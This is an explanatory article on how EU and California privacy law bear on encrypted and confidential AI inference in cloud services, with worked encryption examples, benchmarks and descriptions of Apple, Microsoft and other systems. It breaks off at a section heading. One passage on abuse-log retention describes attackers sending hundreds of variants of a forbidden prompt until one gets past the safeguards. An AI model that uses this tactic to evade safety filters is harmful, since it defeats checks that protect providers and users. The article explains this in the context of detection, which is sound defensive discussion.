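# How Privacy Law Affects the Use of Encrypted and Privacy-Preserving AI in Cloud Services

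## What happens to personal data when a cloud service runs a model on it

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output, such as a summary of a document. In ordinary cloud inference, the provider's computers hold the input as plaintext (readable, unencrypted data) while the model computes on it. Private inference runs the model so that the company operating it cannot read the client's data. One type, encrypted inference, relies on cryptography alone. It uses either homomorphic encryption (HE), which allows computation on data that stays encrypted, or secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result together without any of them seeing the whole input. The other type, confidential inference, decrypts the data only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator should not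 be able to look into.

Two privacy laws often come up in discussions of these techniques. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data and has applied since May 2018. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is a state law that took effect in January 2020 and that voters expanded later that year. Companies that sell private inference often present both laws as a reason to buy it. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry body that promotes TEEs, argued in a white paper that the GDPR's fines, which can reach 4% of gross annual revenue, give organisations a strong incentive to protect data during computation as well as in storage. But a law can penalise careless security without obliging a cloud provider to make its clients' data unreadable to itself. The question is whether the GDPR and the CCPA require the provider to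 be unable to read the data, reward it for being unable to, or do neither.

### The path of a request

Suppose a hospital in the EU sends a patient's discharge letter to a US cloud company's language model and asks for a summary. The letter contains the patient's name, date of birth, diagnosis and medication. A second client, a retailer in California, uses the same service to sort its customer-support chats by type of complaint. Customers also disclose a great deal in these chats, and CX Today's *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* lists call transcripts, complaints and account information among the records that can contain sensitive personal details. Both requests pass through the provider's systems in the same way.

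Security engineers describe data as in transit while it crosses a network, at rest while it is in storage, and in use while a computer is working on it. Encrypting data in transit and at rest is now routine. But cloud services commonly process data in clear text, and someone without authorisation may read or alter it at that point, as Massimo Attoresi noted in writing for the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

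The hospital's software sends the letter, the instruction and the choice of model in a request over HTTPS, the protocol that also secures web pages. HTTPS uses an encryption layer called TLS, so anyone tapping the line sees only scrambled data. TLS protects the request only until it reaches the other end of the connection, however, which is usually a front-end server that receives traffic for many services and is separate from the machine that runs the model. According to Google Cloud, a system in its network called the Google Front End decrypts the request, screens out denial-of-service attacks and routes the request to the right service. Google encrypts the request again before sending it on, and the receiving service decrypts it, so the letter is briefly unencrypted at the front end and unencrypted again at the service.

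The server that decrypts a request may belong to a subcontractor. For requests to its dedicated EU and US addresses, OpenAI uses a service of the network company Cloudflare so that decryption takes place in the region the client has chosen. A hospital that uses the EU address keeps decryption in Europe, but Cloudflare's machines may be the first to hold its request in readable form.

Once the request reaches the model server, software splits the letter into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and loads the numbers into the memory of an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU that performs the model's arithmetic. The model multiplies these numbers by its own parameters through many layers and produces the summary one token at a time. Ordinary encryption destroys the numerical relationships this arithmetic depends on, so the server has to decrypt the letter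 first. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 description of its cloud system for AI requests, gives this as the reason a cloud model cannot use end-to-end encryption of the kind that protects iMessage. That encryption works for messaging because the service only has to deliver messages, not compute on their content.

As the model processes the letter, it also stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, and uses them for every new word it writes. These are arrays of numbers, not text, but they replace the letter in the rest of the computation. Providers tend to keep them, as discussed below.

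Other programs besides the model usually handle the plaintext. Microsoft, for example, checks prompts and outputs in real time with filters for harmful content, which need readable input too. A provider that wanted to stop reading its clients' data would also need a new way to run these checks.

### Who can reach the plaintext

In a conventional cloud, the client has to trust several layers. The Confidential Computing Consortium lists the hardware and its firmware, the host machine's operating system, the hypervisor (software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones) and the orchestration system that assigns work to machines. Anyone who controls one of these layers may be able to read data in memory. In the 2013 breach of the US retail chain Target, malware copied payment-card data from the memory of the shops' tills, where the data was briefly unencrypted.

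Apple gives more mundane examples. A load balancer, the component that spreads requests across servers, might record thousands of user requests during troubleshooting. An administrator trying to rescue data from a failing server might copy users' data along with everything else. Ransomware groups try to steal administrators' credentials because they give the same access. Apple wrote this to introduce a competing design, but the examples hold whether or not that design is better. They show that plaintext in memory can end up in a log file without anyone intending it, and that outsiders have little means of checking a provider's promise that this has not happened.

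Providers restrict what their own staff can do. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" model for Bedrock, the model service run by Amazon's cloud division, with exceptions for detecting abuse. AWS's *Data encryption* describes encryption for Bedrock data at rest and in transit, but the service's software still computes on readable data.

### What remains after the reply

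The summary returns to the hospital over the same encrypted links. The model retains nothing from the exchange because answering a request does not change its parameters. Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless for this reason. The large providers also promise not to train models on business clients' prompts unless the client agrees. However, copies of the letter may remain elsewhere in the provider's systems.

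Providers keep some data for speed. If the hospital sends a second question about the same letter, the provider can reuse the stored keys and values instead of computing them again. OpenAI may keep them encrypted on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google caches inputs, outputs and derived data in memory, also for up to 24 hours. On some models, it writes the derived data to durable storage when memory runs short. Google does this by default, but a client can switch off the durable cache or all caching.

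Providers keep other copies to support particular features. One of OpenAI's main interfaces for text models stores responses for at least 30 days unless the client turns storage off, and its interface for ongoing conversations stores the conversations until the client deletes them. If a hospital's developers use the first interface to produce patient summaries and leave the default setting unchanged, OpenAI will store those summaries for at least 30 days.

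The copies that providers keep to detect misuse cause the most friction with clients. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Microsoft runs automated checks for signs of abuse and may then store a sample of the client's prompts and outputs for human review. It keeps the sample in the client's geography, and for models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the reviewers are employees located there. If the system flagged the discharge letter, a Microsoft employee in Europe could read it.

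Clients with strict confidentiality duties have sought zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed the request. OpenAI grants it only on approval, and some features still store data when it is active. If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review even under zero data retention.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has retained prompts and outputs for its most capable models, the Mythos class, which includes the widely available Claude Fable 5 and its successors. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days, both on Anthropic's own platform and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps this data because some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. An attacker may send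 hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and detecting this requires software that compares many requests. Anthropic says its staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, and that approved reviewers gain access only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged the content.

Many regulated companies objected to the rule, and both Anthropic and OpenAI responded by moving the stored data out of their own custody. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which the logs can be stored in the client's cloud account and encrypted with the client's keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic and send warnings to the client, whose staff investigate. Eligible clients may use the Fable models with zero data retention until the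 scheme is ready. OpenAI announced a similar system in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that if the system flags a request, OpenAI personnel will receive only a signal indicating the type of activity.

These schemes reduce the number of people who can see the letter, and a hospital would have good reason to prefer them to a log on the provider's servers. But they do not make inference private, because the provider's memory still holds the letter as plaintext while the model runs. Zero data retention applies only after the reply, and regional processing only determines the country in which the plaintext appears. Software that looks for patterns across prompts also has to read them, regardless of who owns the storage.

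### Whom the two laws cover

The GDPR protects personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person" (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The discharge letter is personal data and also health data, one of the special categories for which the GDPR sets stricter conditions.

Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) covers processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. The hospital is therefore bound even if the accelerator that handles the letter is in Virginia. Article 3 also covers organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Large US cloud companies generally contract with European clients through European subsidiaries,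 so those subsidiaries fall directly under the law.

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which process it on a controller's behalf. The hospital is the controller because it decided to have discharge letters summarised and chose the service. The cloud company is its processor and has to follow its instructions under a binding contract. If a processor goes beyond those instructions and sets its own purposes, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that part of the processing. Keeping abuse-monitoring logs could make the provider a controller, because it keeps them at least partly to enforce its own usage policies. Its role depends on the contract and on what it actually does with the logs.

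California's CCPA covers fewer kinds of organizations than the GDPR. It applies to a "business", a for-profit company that does business in California, decides why and how to process consumers' personal information, and meets at least one of three tests: it has annual revenue above an inflation-adjusted threshold ($26.625 million since January 2025); it buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year; or it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. A consumer is any California resident. "Personal information" is the counterpart of the GDPR's personal data, and it includes information that someone could reasonably link to a household. AGORA's *California AB 1170, SEC. 27-28 (CCPA Amendment 2025)* (2025) reproduces these definitions as the state legislature amended them in 2025.

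A retailer with sales of a few hundred million dollars is a business under the CCPA's first test, and its support chats are personal information because they contain names, addresses and order numbers. The cloud company is its "service provider", roughly the Californian equivalent of a processor, but only if a written contract limits its use of the data to specified business purposes. Without such a contract, the law may treat the cloud company as a third party, and the retailer's customers may then have a right to object to the transfer. The CCPA does not cover many hospitals, because they are public or non-profit, and it exempts most patient records that federal or state medical-privacy law already governs.

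Under both laws, the provider's role depends on who makes decisions about the data and what the contract allows. The definitions of "processor" and "service provider" do not depend on whether the provider can read the data. The GDPR's definition of processing also includes storing and transmitting data, which a provider can do without being able to read it.

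## Inference on encrypted or split data

To summarise the hospital's discharge letter, a provider has to compute on its contents, and the two kinds of encrypted inference do this differently. With HE, the client sends encrypted values, called ciphertexts, whose structure lets the provider do arithmetic on the numbers inside them. With MPC, the client splits each number into random-looking pieces, called shares, and sends each share to a different computer, which works only on that share. Most of a neural network's arithmetic is weighted sums, in which the model multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the products. One small sum is enough to show how both methods work.

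### A weighted sum on encrypted numbers

Suppose the hospital's inputs are 3 and 2, and the provider's model has weights 2 and 4. The answer is 2·3 + 4·2 = 14. An encryption scheme that the cryptographer Pascal Paillier published in 1999 lets the provider compute this answer without seeing the 3 or the 2.

The hospital chooses two prime numbers, 5 and 7, keeps them secret and publishes their product, n = 35. To encrypt a number m smaller than 35, it picks a random number r that shares no factor with 35 and computes

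c = (1 + 35m) · r³⁵ mod 1225

Here 1225 is 35², and "mod 1225" means the remainder after division by 1225. For the input 3, the hospital picks r = 2. Since 2³⁵ mod 1225 is 18, it multiplies 106 by 18 to get 1908, and 1908 mod 1225 is 683. For the input 2, it picks r = 3. Since 3³⁵ mod 1225 is 607, it multiplies 71 by 607 to get 43,097, and 43,097 mod 1225 is 222. The provider receives only 683 and 222. Because r is random, encrypting 3 again would normally produce a different ciphertext, so the provider cannot recognise repeated inputs.

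Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the numbers inside them. The reason is that (1 + 35a)(1 + 35b) = 1 + 35(a + b) + 1225ab, and the last term vanishes mod 1225. Raising a ciphertext to the fourth power therefore multiplies the number inside by 4. The provider applies its weights as powers:

683² · 222⁴ mod 1225 = 989 · 1031 mod 1225 = 459

The hospital receives 459 and raises it to the power 12, the least common multiple of 5 − 1 and 7 − 1. This cancels the random factors and leaves 981. The hospital subtracts 1 and divides by 35 to get 28. It then multiplies by 3, because 3 · 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 35. The result is 84, and 84 mod 35 is 14. Decryption depends on knowing 5 and 7. Anyone can factor 35, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

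Paillier's scheme can add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones, but it cannot multiply two encrypted numbers. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, classes such schemes as partially homomorphic in *Homomorphic encryption (HE)*. "Somewhat" homomorphic schemes allow a limited amount of both addition and multiplication, and fully homomorphic schemes allow any amount. A language model needs a fully homomorphic scheme because it repeatedly multiplies together numbers derived from its encrypted input.

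### The same sum on split numbers

For MPC, the hospital uses two servers, A and B, run by different organisations. It splits 3 into 10 and 28, whose sum, 38, leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 35. It splits 2 into 20 and 17, whose sum, 37, leaves a remainder of 2. Server A receives 10 and 20, and server B receives 28 and 17. Both servers have the weights.

Server A computes 2·10 + 4·20 = 100, which leaves 30 when divided by 35. Server B computes 2·28 + 4·17 = 124, which leaves 19. The hospital adds 30 and 19 to get 49, which leaves 14. The operator of server A cannot work out the first input from the share 10, because every possible input from 0 to 34 matches some share that server B might hold. The protection depends on the two operators not comparing what they hold, rather than on a hard mathematical problem.

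The servers did not have to communicate to compute this sum, but they do to multiply two split numbers. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026), a comparison of MPC and HE on the same hardware, describes the usual technique, known as a Beaver triple. Before the request arrives, the servers obtain shares of two random numbers and of their product, without either operator learning the numbers. If these are a = 33 and b = 29, their product leaves 12 on division by 35. To multiply the hidden 3 by the hidden 2, the servers reveal to each other the differences 3 − 33 and 2 − 29, which are 5 and 8 modulo 35. The differences disclose nothing, because a and b are random and secret. The product is then ab + 5b + 8a + 5·8, or 12 + 145 + 264 + 40 = 461, which leaves 6 on division by 35. Each server can compute its own share of this expression, since it holds shares of a, b and ab. The servers can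 use each triple only once, and each multiplication that depends on an earlier one requires another round of messages.

### Why neural networks are harder

HE and MPC run into different difficulties when the computation is as large as a language model. Most recent work on running models under HE uses CKKS, a fully homomorphic scheme that packs tens of thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and computes with them approximately. Each value carries a small random error, or noise, which grows with every operation. Each multiplication also uses up part of a fixed allowance that the ciphertext starts with.

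How much of this allowance a computation uses depends on its multiplicative depth, the longest chain of multiplications in which each needs the result of the one before. Computing x⁸ has a depth of three, because the server can square x, square the result and square it again. A language model has dozens of layers with many such chains, so the allowance repeatedly runs out. The server must then use bootstrapping, a computationally demanding procedure that turns a ciphertext with no allowance left into a fresh one with the same contents, without decrypting it. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, ran Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words), which required 5,890 bootstraps.

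Steps that are not weighted sums cause further trouble. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, use a function called softmax to calculate how much each word should influence the others. Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the proportions are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *SecDTD* (2026), a method for speeding up secure inference, follows the usual practice of treating the exponentials and the division as separate phases.

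CKKS offers neither exponentials nor division, so the server has to approximate them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 approximates eˣ well near zero, giving 1.625 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 1.649, but at x = 5 it gives 18.5 instead of 148.4. Covering a wider range of inputs requires a higher-degree polynomial, and so more multiplications. This problem is worse for language models because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reduced these outliers without retraining the model, by adding extra tokens at the start of the prompt and rotating the model's internal coordinates so that one large value spreads across many smaller ones.

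Developers choose the range for each polynomial by running sample texts through the model. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ranges were broadly similar across two general collections of English text. They warn that some inputs could still fall outside these ranges, so they add safety margins. A value outside the range could distort the hospital's summary, and the provider would struggle to notice because it handles only ciphertext.

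Communication is the main bottleneck in MPC. A server cannot tell from its share whether the hidden number is positive or negative, so even a simple comparison takes several rounds of messages. Huang and colleagues modelled a round-trip delay of 70 milliseconds between distant sites and 0.02 milliseconds within one site. With those delays, a protocol with 1,000 successive rounds spends 70 seconds waiting between distant sites and 0.02 seconds within one site. The researchers treat the longer delay as realistic because servers in the same building under the same management are hard to regard as independent.

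Function secret sharing reduces the rounds of communication between servers. Each server receives keys in advance, each encoding half of a function such as a comparison, and evaluates its half on its own. The keys are large and cannot be reused. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports that, even with this technique, non-linear steps and the rescaling of numbers account for most of the remaining overhead on GPUs.

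According to *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 systems, softmax and other non-linear functions therefore take most of the time in both methods, whereas large matrix multiplications take most of the time in ordinary inference.

### Time and data per request

In 2016, Ran Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues presented CryptoNets, an early system for applying small neural networks to encrypted data. The fastest results for Llama-3-8B under HE date from 2026. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed an encrypted 128-token prompt in 21.6 seconds on eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. This is close to the 20 seconds achieved by Sylph, a successor to Park and colleagues' system, but Sylph's developers tuned its plan by hand, while TurboFHE's software works out the plan automatically.

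The leading MPC results are older. SIGMA (2024) uses function secret sharing between two servers, PUMA (2023) uses three servers, and BumbleBee (2025) combines HE with MPC between a client and a server. The table compares these systems with ordinary inference. The HE times are for processing the prompt, and the MPC times are for generating one token or for one pass through the model.

| System | Method | Model and input | Hardware | Time | Data exchanged |
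|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference, measured by Jayashankar and colleagues | None | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 1 B200 GPU | 0.02 s | Plain text |
| You and colleagues | HE | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 8 RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | 21.6 s | Encrypted prompt and result |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | HE | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 8 B200 GPUs | 43 s | Encrypted prompt and result |
| Fan and colleagues | HE | Llama-3-8B, 128 tokens | 1 H100 GPU | 366 s | Encrypted prompt and result |
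| Park and colleagues | HE | Llama-2-7B, 4,096 tokens, of which 128 encrypted | 8 RTX 4090 GPUs | 85 s, then 33 s per output token | Encrypted part of prompt and result |
| SIGMA, reported by Das and colleagues | MPC, 2 servers | 7 to 13 billion parameters | GPUs | 23–38 s | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys |
| PUMA, reported by Das and colleagues | MPC, 3 servers | 7 billion parameters | Servers on a 20 Gbps local network | 164 s | 2.1 GB |
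| BumbleBee, reported by Das and colleagues | HE and MPC | 7 billion parameters | CPUs | 832 s | 5.6 GB |

These numbers can't be used to rank the systems. Das and colleagues found directly comparable results for only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems they reviewed. The SIGMA time, for example, excludes producing and distributing the keys. PUMA's developers reported about five minutes for the first token, and the 164 seconds in the table is the extra time for a second.

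On a single B200 GPU, Jayashankar and colleagues' encrypted run took 241 seconds, about 12,000 times as long as the ordinary run, which took 0.02 seconds. Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 systems based on CKKS in *SoK* and also found a gap of roughly four orders of magnitude. They concluded that the method now works for large models but is still impractical for many applications in which a person is waiting for the answer.

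Inference under homomorphic encryption (HE) has quickly become faster. Jayashankar and colleagues estimate that NEXUS, an earlier HE system, would have needed 13,271 seconds for 128 tokens on four A100 GPUs. Their own system took 155 seconds on the same hardware. Much of the speedup came from better use of memory. The team compressed Llama-3-8B's weights, which occupy 112 terabytes once encoded for HE, to just under one terabyte.

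After the model reads the hospital's prompt, writing a 100-token summary would take another 55 minutes at the 33 seconds per token that Park and colleagues measured. Their method also assumes that most of the prompt is harmless and that the client can put the confidential part at the end. A discharge letter has personal details throughout and is usually longer than 128 tokens. Encrypting all of it would take much more computation, because some of the work in attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the systems they surveyed ran an unmodified model with the entire prompt encrypted.

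Classification is less demanding than text generation. A retailer can sort support chats by type of complaint with a model such as BERT-Base, which has 110 million parameters. In a test by You and colleagues, BERT-Base took 4.94 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens on eight H100 GPUs, so 100,000 short chats would take nearly six days if processed one after another. Without encryption, the same work would take about 12 minutes on a single H100, at the 0.007 seconds per run that Jayashankar and colleagues measured. The retailer could tolerate the longer wait for a monthly report, though it would pay for much more computing time. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest similar uses that don't need an immediate answer, such as predicting genetic risk from patient data or searching a law firm's documents for evidence.

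HE also requires the client to send the server evaluation keys before any request. These keys let the server carry out operations such as multiplication but not decrypt anything. Jayashankar and colleagues put their total size at 10 to 50 GB for machine-learning tasks. The server can reuse them for later requests, unlike the one-time keys in MPC. Huang and colleagues found that the monetary cost of MPC depends mostly on how much data the servers exchange, since cloud companies charge for network traffic by the gigabyte. They expect hardware trends to favour HE, because computing speed usually improves faster than communication.

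Commercial models are much larger than any of these. Das and colleagues found that the largest dense model anyone had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, a record unchanged since 2024, while public models had passed a trillion. They projected that a model with 70 billion parameters would need between about two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the method. The interactive methods would exchange 18 to 58 GB per token, which takes 24 to 77 minutes on a 100 Mbps connection however fast the processors are. Ma and colleagues sped up SIGMA's approach by 1.24 to 1.5 times and shrank its keys by 20% to 24% on BERT and GPT-style models, but these gains do not change the scale of the problem. Confidential inference, which decrypts the data inside protected hardware, avoids most of this computation and communication but gives up the purely mathematical guarantee.

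### Specialised chips and deployed systems

Several research groups have designed chips for HE. *WHET* (2026) describes an accelerator that completes a CKKS bootstrap in 0.915 milliseconds, the first design to take less than one millisecond. It ran 12 to 15 times faster than a leading software library running on a B200 GPU. On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, it was 1.6 to 3.2 times faster than earlier chip designs.

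Jayashankar and colleagues examined earlier designs whose performance figures come from simulations, not manufactured chips. Those designs cannot run Llama-3-8B, because every step is planned in advance and the model does not fit in their memory. Huang and colleagues knew of no HE accelerator on sale in April 2026. Even a fifteenfold speedup on a full language model would leave encrypted inference several hundred times slower than ordinary inference.

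Companies have deployed HE at scale for simpler tasks. Apple introduced two such features for the iPhone in 2024. One identifies landmarks in a user's photos. The phone turns part of the picture into a list of numbers and encrypts it, and Apple's server compares the encrypted list with its index of landmarks. The other lets an app look up an unknown caller's number without revealing it to the company behind the app. Microsoft's Edge browser uses HE to check saved passwords against lists of leaked ones. These lookups consist mostly of additions and a short chain of multiplications, much like the weighted sum above, so they need little or no bootstrapping. Apple does not use HE for requests to its large cloud-based language models, which process decrypted data in Private Cloud Compute.

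### What stays exposed

Cryptography protects the hospital's input while the provider computes on it, but the result becomes ordinary data once the hospital decrypts it. For example, HE does not protect a decrypted summary that the hospital pastes into an ordinary email. The ICO advises clients to protect decrypted outputs separately if they contain personal information, and to guard the private key closely because anyone who obtains it can read the outputs.

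Encryption also does not limit what someone can infer from a model's or database's answers. A person who asks many slightly different questions about a set of records may be able to work out one individual's details by comparing the replies, or even reconstruct the records. The ICO recommends limiting how many queries a user can submit. Repeated queries can also help a client copy the provider's model, which Jayashankar and colleagues explicitly exclude from what their system protects against. Encryption makes both kinds of attack harder for the provider to detect, since the misuse filters described above need readable prompts. The provider could run a filter on the ciphertext, but only the client could decrypt the result.

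Metadata remains visible as well. The provider can see the length of the prompt, how many tokens the model produces and which model the client chose, and it normally knows the client's account and the time of the request. In MPC, the volume of traffic reveals similar information. A provider that received long encrypted requests from a hospital's oncology department every weekday afternoon could draw some conclusions without reading them.

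The remaining weakness is a provider that does not follow the protocol. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume a "semi-honest" provider, meaning one that follows the protocol but may try to learn from what it sees. Only four protect against a provider that deviates from it. With HE, a dishonest provider still could not simply decrypt the letter, but it could run a cheaper model than the one the hospital paid for or return a false result, and the hospital would have no built-in way to detect this. Some protocols check the computation, but they add substantial overhead.

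MPC also carries a risk of collusion. If the operators of servers A and B combined the shares 10 and 28, they would learn the hospital's value, 3. A contract can forbid this and separate ownership can make it less likely, but the mathematics cannot prevent it. European guidance on sending data abroad accepts split processing only under conditions that address this risk.

A client also cannot adopt either method on its own. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security measures for hosted models, every cryptographic method it covers needs the provider to run the protocol. A hospital that wanted encrypted summaries from a commercial model would have to persuade the provider to rebuild its service around the protocol, or run an open model such as Llama under its own control.

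## Inference inside protected hardware

Because confidential inference decrypts the discharge letter inside a TEE, the hospital has to trust the hardware. It also needs a way to check remotely that the hardware is genuine and is running the software the provider promised.

Trusted execution environments come in two main forms. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX with complex AI software. However, TDX requires the client to trust the entire operating system inside the virtual machine, instead of the small library that SGX needs.

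### From start-up to reply

When the provider's server starts a confidential VM, the processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host operating system never receive. An administrator who copies that memory gets only ciphertext.

The hardware also measures the software it loads. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the data changes. To cover several pieces of software, the hardware can add each one to a running value M:

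M₁ = H(M₀, firmware)
M₂ = H(M₁, operating system)
M₃ = H(M₂, inference program)

Here H is the hash function and M₀ is a fixed starting value. M₃ matches the expected value only if the server loaded exactly these three pieces in this order. A provider that added one line to the inference program to save prompts would change M₃.

The processor then signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker has certified. This signed evidence is the attestation. Language models usually need a GPU as well, and recent Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode with its own attestation report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the two fit together: the GPU starts in a protected state and releases its session keys only after the evidence passes the checks.

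A program called a verifier compares the evidence with a list of approved values. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates. It also sends a fresh random number that the evidence must include, so nobody can reuse an old report. If everything matches, a key service sends a decryption key into the confidential VM over a secure channel.

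The hospital can now send the letter. In ordinary inference, the front-end server removes the TLS encryption and can read the request. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* describes a service that adds another layer of encryption with a protocol called Oblivious HTTP. The hospital's software encrypts the prompt with a public key, and only the TEE has the matching private key. Microsoft's systems for load balancing, authentication and billing still handle the request, but the prompt stays encrypted. The hospital can also send its requests through a proxy outside Microsoft's cloud, which makes them harder to link to the hospital.

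Software inside the confidential VM decrypts the letter, splits it into tokens and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. If the model runs on several GPUs, the links between them are encrypted too. The GPU computes on plaintext in its own memory, and its confidential mode stops the host machine from reading that memory. The summary returns by the same path to the confidential VM, where software encrypts it for the hospital before it leaves.

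### Who holds the keys and checks the evidence

The processor generates the key that protects the VM's memory, and neither the provider nor the client holds it. Who controls the other keys varies by service.

Commercial providers usually run both the key service and the verifier. Microsoft's key service creates the keys for encrypting prompts and replaces them periodically. It gives the private keys only to confidential VMs that meet a published policy. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview*, the VMs prove this with evidence from Microsoft's attestation service. The hospital's software checks that the public key comes from the approved key service, but relies on Microsoft to inspect the GPU server.

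Attestation does not always protect the client's data from the provider. In NVIDIA's flow, the model's owner decides when to release the key that unlocks the model's weights. The owner can therefore stop a cloud host from copying the model while its own software reads every prompt. A hospital considering a service that uses confidential computing still has to ask whose data the TEE protects, and from whom.

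A client can also do the checking itself. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in TEEs, publishes its code and records the expected measurement of each release in a public log. The client's software compares the evidence from the processor and the GPU with that log before it sends any data. Tinfoil cannot change the code without changing the expected measurement, and anyone can see a change to the log.

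A hospital that wants still more control can rent a confidential VM, run an open model in it and keep its keys in a separate key manager. Fortanix sells a key manager that releases the key only after checking the processor's report with AMD's, Intel's or Microsoft's services and the GPU's report with Nvidia's. If the hospital runs the key manager on its own premises, the cloud company never has custody of the key. The hospital still depends on the chip makers to confirm that the chips are genuine, and it has to maintain the model and the surrounding software.

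### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device to process itself. It is the most thoroughly documented service of this kind.

Apple requires its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) service to use a person's data only to answer their request. Nobody but the user may see the data, including Apple's staff during processing, and no copy may remain in a log afterwards. Because a server might still write data to its disk by accident, each PCC server creates new storage encryption keys whenever it restarts and does not save the old ones, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

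Apple also removed the tools that administrators normally use to log in and inspect a running server. PCC servers can send out only the measurements and log entries that Apple has specified in advance. This addresses the risk that an engineer fixing a fault copies users' requests along with the technical data. It also makes faults harder to diagnose, which is one reason ordinary cloud services keep such tools.

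Another rule is that attackers who want one particular person's data should have no way to steer that person's requests to a server they have compromised. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address from Apple, and the request does not identify the user to the system that chooses a server.

Apple lets outsiders check PCC by publishing the software it runs and recording the measurement of each release in a public log that Apple can add to but not delete from. A device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements appear in the log. Researchers can use a Mac to inspect releases, check the log for consistency, start a release in a virtual machine and modify it to look for weaknesses, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Apple has also published the source code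 of some components and pays for reports of flaws. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026), accompanied by an audit report from the accounting firm Ernst & Young, covers only PCC's provisioning system in the year to April 2026.

PCC originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to Google Cloud, on servers with Intel processors that support TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

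In this version, Apple adds protections beyond the confidential VM. It treats the host machine's software and firmware as capable of exposing user data, so it extends the ban on administrator access to them and publishes them for inspection. It keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, and it requires attestation from at least two independent vendors for the most sensitive components. The keys are kept in a separate confidential VM that receives no outside input. When Apple announced the expansion, it said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

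Microsoft's service uses many of the same techniques, including attestation, confidential VMs and prompts that stay encrypted while the front-end servers route them. But its documentation describes confidential inferencing for only one model, OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech. Mark Russinovich (2026), chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, still listed the service as a preview in slides for that year's Confidential Computing Summit. A hospital could use it to transcribe a doctor's dictated letter but would need another tool to summarise it. Meta runs a comparable system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. Like PCC, it serves the company's own users, and a hospital cannot rent it for its own work.

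### How much slower it is

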